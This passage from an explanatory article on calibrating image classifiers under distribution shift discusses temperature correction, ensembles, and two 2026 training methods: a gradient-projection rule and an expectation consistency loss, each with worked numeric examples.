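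Roschewitz and colleagues found that no special loss was consistently better than the standard one once they corrected the scores after training. They therefore advise using the standard loss if a later correction is possible. Combining label smoothing with a later correction also calls for care, because label smoothing can make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above errors, so the errors are harder to find. The researchers measured ECE and the Brier score, which would not show this worse ranking separately.

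Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction the researchers used. Correcting each model before averaging their predictions gave better calibration on shifted images, while correcting the average often worked better on familiar ones.

This is probably because averaging lowers confidence where the models disagree. If three models give "truck" scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. Models disagree less on familiar pictures, but their average may still be slightly underconfident there. A temperature fitted to the average on familiar pictures would raise confidence on all pictures, including shifted ones where the disagreement was a useful warning.

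Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse. The best results overall came from fitting a separate temperature for each model on ordinary pictures, then averaging the models, which had all started from foundation models. This method needs only labelled familiar pictures, but three models take about three times the computation of one. Ensembles can also improve the ranking, as Rabanser and Papernot found with five networks.

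### Changing the training

Two methods from 2026 build the correction into training. The first, a filtering method by Zhang and colleagues, cuts the selected training pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards small, rapid changes within each block, much as JPEG compression does.

Their rule for protecting calibration on familiar pictures works on the training updates. At each step, they compute one gradient g for the main loss and another, c, for a calibration loss on the unfiltered training pictures. If g · c is negative, following g would increase the calibration error, and they replace g with

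g − (g · c / |c|²) × c

For g = (2, −1) and c = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), which removes the part of the step that would have harmed calibration and leaves the rest unchanged.

This guarantee is approximate, holds only for small steps and covers training pictures, on which a network is usually more accurate than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also preserved calibration on familiar test data. The developer doesn't need pictures from the new conditions but has to retrain the network. Their tests covered corruptions, real-world shifts and changes in the kinds of object, which makes them weaker evidence for rotated pictures than the CIFAR-10 tests of Tomani and colleagues.

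The second method uses unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. Entropy minimization does too, but it rewards confident answers. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, instead ask what must stay the same for a model to stay calibrated after a shift. They assume a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

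They prove that calibration carries over exactly when, at every score, the average true probability of each class stays the same. Suppose half the familiar pictures with a score of 0.8 for "cat" have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half have 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the score is calibrated. If three quarters of the new pictures at this score have a true probability of 0.7 and the rest have 0.9, the average drops to 0.75 and the score is too high. If all of them have a true probability of 0.8, the score is still calibrated, even though the pictures are entirely different.

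Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training loss. An extra output layer estimates the true probabilities, and the loss penalizes differences between the layer's average estimate on familiar pictures and its average estimate on new ones with similar scores. They report that the method worked on simulated and real shifts. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, the added loss targets calibration and does not directly reward a better ranking.

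The method's weak point is the extra layer, which learns from labelled familiar pictures and uses the same features as the classifier. If a horizontal 1 produces nearly the same features as a 7, the extra layer will probably also assign "7" a high probability, and the error won't show up in the loss. The upside-down camera also violates the assumption of covariate shift.
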